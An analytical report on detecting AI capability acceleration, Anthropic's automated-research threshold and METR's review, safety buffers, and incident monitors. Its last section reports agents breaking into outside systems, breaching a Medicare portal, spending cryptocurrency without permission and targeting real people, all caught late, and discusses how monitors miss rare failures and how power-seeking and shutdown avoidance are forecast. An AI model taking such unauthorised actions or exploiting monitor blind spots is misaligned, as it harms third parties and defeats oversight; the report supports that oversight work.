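This is a strong objection to claims about how fast AI is "really" improving. It is weaker against an alarm with a preset index and threshold, as long as people take the alarm to mean only that models are ahead of schedule on those tests.

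### Detecting a simulated doubling

With only one clear acceleration on record, Ho and colleagues tested their method on invented ones:

1. They simulated models whose capability rose at about the real pace until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. The benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace.
2. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%.
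3. They estimated the index from those scores alone, and fitted one slope before and one after a breakpoint that they also estimated from the data.
4. The alarm sounded if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

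The researchers then simulated histories without acceleration, and the alarm sounded in 38% of them on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the pace doubled in one out of ten periods examined and the alarm caught every doubling, only 23% of alarms would be real at the average false-alarm rate. The figure would be 44% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 17% at the highest.

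The quick detection and the false alarms probably have the same cause. Soon after a suspected break, there are few new models from which to estimate the slope, so the estimate varies widely and often crosses the threshold by chance. That would also explain why larger accelerations were not much easier to detect. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate further, and suggest that established statistical methods for monitoring a series over time might work better.

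### What a threshold of exactly two does

The alarm did not go off on real data. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before April 2024 to 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. A threshold of 1.9 would have triggered the alarm. Someone who saw only the yes-or-no result would have concluded that nothing had happened, although the pace had nearly doubled. When sparser data from before 2023 was included, the ratio was about 1.7.

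If the pace truly doubles, the estimated ratio will still fall below 2 about half the time, so a threshold of 2 misses about half of all doublings, and more data do not help. A lower threshold catches more of them but gives more false alarms at first.

The table gives a rough calculation of this trade-off from recent ECI data. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new record came every 53 days on average, and the records scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The figures apply when the analyst knows the date of the possible break and the old pace of 14 points a year. A hit is an alarm that sounds after the pace has doubled.

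| Records since the break | Months between first and last | False alarms, threshold 1.5 | Hits, threshold 1.5 | False alarms, threshold 2 | Hits, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 27% | 73% | 12% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 12% | 88% | 0.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 3% | 97% | Under 0.1% | 50% |

An alarm set at 1.5 would be fairly reliable about five months after a doubling. Real results would be worse, because an analyst who has to search for the date of the break checks many dates, which makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance. Whatever the threshold, publishing the estimated ratio with its margin of error would prevent anyone from reading 1.95 as "no change".

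### Why a straight line wins until the break

In its April 2026 test, Epoch AI compared eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual programming problems. One curve was a single straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a third allowed a break at any date, and the other five steepened in different ways. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for later models, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. They had chosen the error on predictions up to six months ahead as the main score.

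The separate lines did best on the first three measures, but several steepening curves did almost as well, so the test could not establish the exact form of the growth. The single line did best on WeirdML V2, which has too little earlier data for a break to be easy to see. WeirdML V2 also gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, so its scores may depend on skills that developers have neglected in recent training. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

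The comparison of the curves took place after the break. For the ECI, the shortest training period ended in June 2024, so most of the models the curves had to predict came from the faster period. Nobody could have fitted the winning curve in the summer of 2024, because there were no reasoning models to fit its second line to.

Before a break, extending the long-run line usually gives the more accurate forecast in such comparisons. Suppose again that the pace is 14 points a year and records scatter by 1.2 points. One forecaster extends the long-run line, and another extends a line fitted to the last four records to react quickly. Six months ahead, the long-run line has an average squared error of about 1.4 and the four-record line about 8.9, because a line fitted to four points exaggerates chance fluctuations. If the pace doubled at the first of those four records, the four-record line's error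 is still about 8.9, but the long-run line's is about 173.

The quick forecaster has a lower average error than the line if more than about one forecast in 23 falls after such a break. In a record without breaks, its average error is higher, so anyone who chooses by past error will pick the line, which can never predict a change of pace. As with the nowcasts, the average hides the quick forecaster's advantage after a break.

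An analyst can keep the trend line as the baseline forecast and watch separately for models that depart from it. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record score. For early April 2026, the interval's upper limit is about 4.5 points above the trend. A single model would have to be almost four months ahead of the trend to exceed that limit, and a smaller jump would be detectable only over several releases.

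### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. Epoch AI's ECI, the best-known public index, still had no score for it in September, although it was the model that most people were arguing about. Outsiders had to estimate its position on the index from the results that Anthropic and a few testers published.

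The May 2026 blog post *How good is Mythos?* did this for both general and cyber capabilities. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index.

| Measure | Source | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, estimated from its usual benchmarks | *How good is Mythos?* | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| ECI, with a changed set of benchmarks | *How good is Mythos?* | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
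| Cyber benchmarks, May | *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 | 90th percentile 2.6 |
| Cyber index, June | Epoch AI | 7 | 3 to 13 |

On Anthropic's internal index, which covers only its own models, the lead was five to seven months.

The two cyber estimates differ so much partly because some testers used an early version of the model, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Several of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so a stronger model could hardly score higher. The gap became clear once researchers published harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. So for about two months, a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws could look like ordinary progress.

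Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in *finding* flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview and got one minor vulnerability and four false positives.

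Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations for the model's lead:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not keep increasing at that rate.
- Models were acquiring general skills for long tasks, which would keep progress fast.
- AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to cause the jump.

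Todd thought the first two most plausible. The public scores support the idea of catching up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below the ECI trend for the best models from any developer. By the estimates above, Mythos Preview was 0.8 to 2 points above it. So between half and three quarters of Anthropic's gain relative to the trend came from closing the earlier gap. There are also signs of extra computing power. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that a larger model should be above trend.

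Part of the lead may also come from the choice of date. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models by their general release, but Mythos Preview by its announcement. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, when the ECI trend was at 161.95, above both estimates for Mythos Preview (160.35 and 161.5).

Todd proposed in advance to check whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend on the ECI. Both were above it, GPT-5.5 Pro by 1.6 points in April and Claude Fable 5 by half a point in June. But these margins were within the normal scatter, and Epoch AI had fitted the trend line partly to those same models. The prediction needed a minimum margin to be informative. No later model set a new record in the data, which run to mid-August. By then the best score was 162.5, which was 2 points below the trend. If the pace had doubled in April, the best score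 should have been about 169.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that it announced in June. Its AI research abilities were on the expected trend, and it was only modestly better than its predecessor at cyber tasks. The evidence up to August therefore favoured a one-off jump over a lasting acceleration.

However, these later models' scores may be too low. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. When a developer restricts a model because it is unusually capable, the public index becomes less accurate at the time people need it to detect a jump.

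In a November assessment of Anthropic that drew on internal data, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The public data do not rule this out, because a single company can speed up while the record for the whole field stays near its trend, especially if the company had been behind.

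### When the tests run out

An index can register a jump only if some of its tests are hard enough for the new model. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's original chart, the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months, so doubling the length of the test tasks would keep them hard enough for only about four more months.

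Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because people have to complete them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models do worse on tasks without checkable answers. In one part of METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.

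The results may also have little bearing on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not prevent an index from detecting a change of pace, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. The index could therefore accelerate without a similar acceleration in practice.

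Changing the tests can make progress appear to accelerate when it has not. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined seven models that METR had measured with both an old and a revised set of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, differences between models were about 21% larger with the new set (95% interval 2% to 39%). An analyst who joined the two series without adjusting them would see progress speed up by about a fifth at the switch. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models measured both ways. Index developers should therefore retest many old models whenever they change the tests.

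Costa's audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026, and 73% of its quantitative results come from METR's time-horizon programme. Those results share tasks and methods, so they can all be wrong in the same way, just as banking crises from a single wave provide less evidence than the same number of independent crises. A second programme that measured the same models independently would help distinguish a real jump from a fault in the tests.

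The audit also shows why outsiders struggle to choose between the explanations for Mythos Preview. To test whether extra computing power caused a jump, they need to know how much the developer used and how capable the model became. Only seven of the 62 systems have public figures for both training compute and time horizon. None of the sample's closed models from 2026 has a public estimate of training compute, so only their developers can test the compute explanation directly.

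## Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic can use internal data of this kind for its own early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. In November 2026, the company declared that it had crossed this threshold. Outsiders can hardly check the claim, because Anthropic defined the threshold, holds the data and decides when the threshold has been crossed.

### What counts as a doubling

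The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to this. The other is a faster pace of progress, for which all of the following must hold:

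- Anthropic observes or expects a year of progress to equal two years at the baseline pace.
- The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

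A doubling has to be measured precisely, but AI's part in it only has to be plausible and substantial. Because the threshold uses the word "expects", Anthropic can also give a warning based on a forecast. Zinner sees good reason for this, because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it. A safety decision that waits for the scores therefore comes too late for that research.

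### From a staff survey to a declaration

Anthropic's earlier evidence included a survey of employees who used Claude Opus 4.6. The company cited it in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. It also asked Anthropic to report indicators that would give an earlier signal.

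The results of surveys like this depend heavily on the question. In METR's own survey that month, the median participant felt three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the tools made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026).

Over the next six months the official position changed several times. The August report appeared on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zinner compared the later documents, which include three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus.

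| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic has missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | The pace has roughly doubled, and Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by 15 July |
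| 9 November | Safety report on Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two positions are compatible because the safety report was about one model, while Anthropic based its declaration on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

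The August wording is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's risk report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator, a measure meant to change before benchmark scores do, implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

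In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not yet crossed it by that date. If they had, the declaration came at least 118 days late. A company working at double its old pace would make nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time.

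### METR's measurement

METR's other report of 5 November covered where Anthropic stood in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR did not test the unreleased models.

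For the main estimate, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. It compared the index's slope since October 2025 with its slope from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also had the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others.

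| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Treating the 95% interval as a probability distribution for the true ratio gives a roughly 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. Even that figure is too precise because, as Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Data from more models would narrow the 95% interval but would not necessarily show which assumption is right.

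METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.7 times the old rate if the contributions are multiplied, or 1.8 times if they are added. Either would meet the threshold, since AI has to account for only a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the acceleration.

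The public cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including forecasts for future models. Releasing the evidence might not end the dispute, because METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

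METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

### How forecasters read the result

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves:

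1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. They would have to improve three times as fast if both sources used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
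2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of each. Multiplying output by r without extra compute then takes r² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

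In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. The polls only weakly support that figure, because staff voted with emoji and METR considered the results very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also assumes that output grows with labour to the power 0.5. If the power were 0.3, the second step would give 10 to 39 times.

The strongest conclusions came from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimated that AI had raised the pace by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4% in even their most aggressive model-based forecast. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best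 human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%.

Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, because Anthropic's safety reports on two earlier models had contained estimates of at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times.

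Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance should require strong evidence before believing it happened. To move from 4% to even odds, they would need METR's findings to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. The public index alone can hardly provide that, because ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 fit about equally well. The redacted evidence might justify the move, and so might a reason to distrust the model behind the 4%.

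In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. He argues that a doubling of the pace through extra labour alone rules out the view that a lack of compute would already have prevented it, but compute could still become the bottleneck later. Someone can therefore accept that the pace has doubled and still doubt that the last condition in Anthropic's policy, that the trend should seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, has been met.

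### What doubters can say

The best objection on the public evidence is that the data may contain a jump as well as a change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart with a jump at the first Mythos model, which belongs to a larger class than Anthropic's earlier ones. With that jump, a pace of 1.63 times the old one fitted the later models quite well. METR's faster trend line rises by about 29 points a year, roughly 1.9 times the old pace of about 15. Over a year, a single jump of about 4 points is enough to make 1.63 times the old pace look like 1.9 times.

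Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change of pace, but that the newest unreleased models are not. dprkay accepts this, and suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size and date of the acceleration.

The baseline is also open to question because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger. To avoid this problem, the policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* extended pace, but METR's main estimate uses the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest extended pace was 10% above that average, METR's estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.7.

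Causes other than AI are also possible. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

The acceleration of 2024 supports this objection. It nearly doubled the slope of the public index, though AI had not taken over the research, and Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models. This is the closest recorded case to a non-event for testing Anthropic's threshold. It suggests that evidence about what caused an acceleration matters at least as much as the slope, but the public cannot see most of that evidence.

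### An alarm with no separate event

In Howe's training runs, the alarm and the ability it warned of were measured separately, so the alarm could be wrong. At Anthropic, a doubled slope on a capability index is the main public evidence for the alarm, and it is also the event the alarm is supposed to warn of. An evaluator who used the index for both would find a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms, regardless of how well the index measured capability. If the benchmarks happened to favor the newest models, the alarm and the event would appear together and both would be spurious.

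The event also has no agreed date, so nobody can calculate a lead time. If the event began in October 2025, when the slope changed, the declaration came about thirteen months late. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, the declaration was about four months late, and if the doubling is still to come, it was early. The October date fits the policy poorly because METR thinks factors other than AI were important at the time.

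Part of the declaration is testable, because Anthropic based it on expected progress. Its index would gain about 8 points in six months at the old pace and about 15 at double the pace. That difference is several times the 1.2 points by which record models scatter around the trend on the public index, so a forecast with a date and a number could be scored within half a year. Anthropic would not have to publish the forecast. METR has already seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and could later report how accurate they were without revealing their contents.

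Such a test would show whether Anthropic can predict its own index, but not whether the index measures anything that matters. Testing that requires an outcome other than the index itself. One candidate is the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, if they and Anthropic agreed beforehand on how to recognise one. Another is the length of the tasks models complete, measured by an outside organisation on tasks Anthropic did not choose.

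Outside assessment is especially important because Anthropic has incentives both to declare the threshold crossed and to avoid doing so. A company that is selling shares may benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, but declaring a crossing invites regulation and commits the company to expensive safety work. These incentives do not prove that Anthropic's own assessment was biased, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was when the company controls the evidence. METR's reviews are so far the only substantial check.

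### Alarms set below the danger level

One answer to late or uncertain readings is a safety buffer. In its 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations", tests whose alarm sounds before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. It aimed to repeat them whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The buffer is needed because a model can pass one test and become dangerous before the next. It should be at least as large as

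pace of progress × time between tests + margin for measurement error

If an index rises 15 points a year, a developer that tests every three months needs a buffer of almost 4 points, plus the margin. If the pace doubles, the index rises that much in about six and a half weeks, so the developer has to test twice as often or move every alarm further from the danger level. An acceleration alarm is therefore useful even to people who doubt that AI will soon automate research, because it shows when the buffers for other dangers have become too small.

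The acceleration threshold has its own buffer. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed it in July but still judged the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date to be low. The planned response reflects this by not requiring Anthropic to stop. The company intends to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of the crossing.

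Supporters of automatic triggers would find this too loose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve developers' safety policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their model policy pairs each risk threshold with a required level of protection, and the company pauses development or deployment if it cannot provide that protection. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, so outsiders could not predict what they would do or tell afterwards whether they had kept their word. The grades predate Anthropic's current policy, but the complaint still applies to its threshold, which took months of argument to cross and has no deadline for the response.

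California's SB 53 may encourage vague policies. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million under the law for each violation of its own policy. A violation is easier to detect if the company has committed to a precise trigger than if it has promised to consider its options.

Sarma and colleagues give indicators a more modest role. They want explicit triggers, tied to observable quantities, for reassessing plans. In their view, forecasts are one input among several, and two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably act differently because their aims and options differ. They also prefer several imperfect signals to any single measure. The figure of 1.97 supports their approach. On Anthropic's index, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, while dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what appear to be two versions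 of the same model. If a rule did nothing at 1.97 and halted development at 2, measurement error could determine whether development stopped.

That is a stronger argument against a single sharp threshold than against fixing responses in advance. Under the Basel rules, the capital buffer for banks rises gradually with the credit gap, so a small error in the gap causes only a small error in the buffer. An AI developer could likewise commit to more frequent tests and outside review as the estimated pace rises from 1.5 to 2 times the baseline, and still use judgement to decide whether to pause. If extra testing started at 1.5 times the baseline, it would have begun by late September, when Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5, about six weeks before it declared the threshold met.

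## Monitors for serious AI incidents

Incident monitors mostly search the transcripts of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Most monitors have encountered few or no serious incidents, so their owners have to judge them largely by the absence of incidents.

### What a clean record proves

If a developer tests a model on 1,000 independent tasks and sees no serious failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious failures is (1 − p)^1,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. For any large number of trials n without a serious failure, the upper limit at the same confidence level is about 3/n.

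A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million tasks. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no detected failures. These limits hold only if the developer would have noticed every failure. If the checks catch only half of them, 1,000 trials with no detected failures show only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

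If 1 task in 100,000 is harmful, a million tasks contain ten harmful ones. A monitor that catches 90% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The table compares this monitor with three possible improvements.

| Monitor | Harmful tasks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every harmful task | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
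| Has a tenth of the false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Passes its alarms to a second monitor | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

The second monitor in the last row confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching the last harmful task does. The first monitor is useful even on its own, since it cuts the number of tasks people must read from a million to about 1,009. As with banking alarms, reading them is worthwhile if each review costs less than about 0.9% of the loss prevented by catching a harmful task.

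In 2026 Anthropic ran a much larger search after learning that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and its model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven test runs, and no others as severe. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to read.

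Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that no others exist. With only four cases, the true detection rate could still be as low as 40%, and Anthropic already knew what those four incidents looked like.

Reports from the public also need sorting. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a contest that offered prizes for clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, or 3%. Some of the others may have been genuine but poorly documented, so 3% is a lower limit on the share of correct reports.

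### Extrapolating from small tests

A developer can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of data. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that a single answer shows the harmful behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
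2. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line: log(share above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.
4. They extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(log n + b) / a.

Converted back into probabilities, the result is

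−log Q(n) = C × n^(1/a)

where Q(n) is the probability of failure that one query in n exceeds, and C is e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor, which is less than 1.

Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. The factor is then 0.75, and the formula predicts that one query in 10,000 will have a failure probability above 0.56%, and one in 100,000 above 2.1%. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the worst query among 100,000 would fail about once in 50 attempts.

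Many small risks can also add up. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a failure probability of only 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with tens or hundreds of thousands. In a second experiment, they gave a model many sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was typically wrong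 by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that often fail, from tests of 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from tests of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of background instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The method was clearly better than the baseline, but its errors were still large. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This advantage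 is important because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so they are sensitive to measurement error. In the example above, if the developer measured 0.05% instead of 0.1% for one query in 1,000, the forecast for one in 100,000 would drop from 2.1% to 0.56%. The experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

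The most serious limitation is that the test queries must resemble real ones, and the developer must know which behaviour to look for. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were told that they had no internet access when they did. The company's pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, and extrapolating from the tests it did run could not have made up for that. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) accepts that some failures become visible only in real use, and uses people's reactions to a model's answers to find them.

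### How late people noticed the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested monitors in practice. The table shows who first noticed four of them and how long after the event.

| Incident | Date | First noticed by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in a second search | About 7 months |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 54 days |
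| OpenAI model spends cryptocurrency without permission | 26 June | OpenAI | 67 to 96 days |
| Agents target real people during a British test | 25–28 July | The tester's security team | Up to 3 days |

In these cases, no monitor raised an alarm before the harmful actions began. At best, the monitors detected incidents late, so their lead time was negative.

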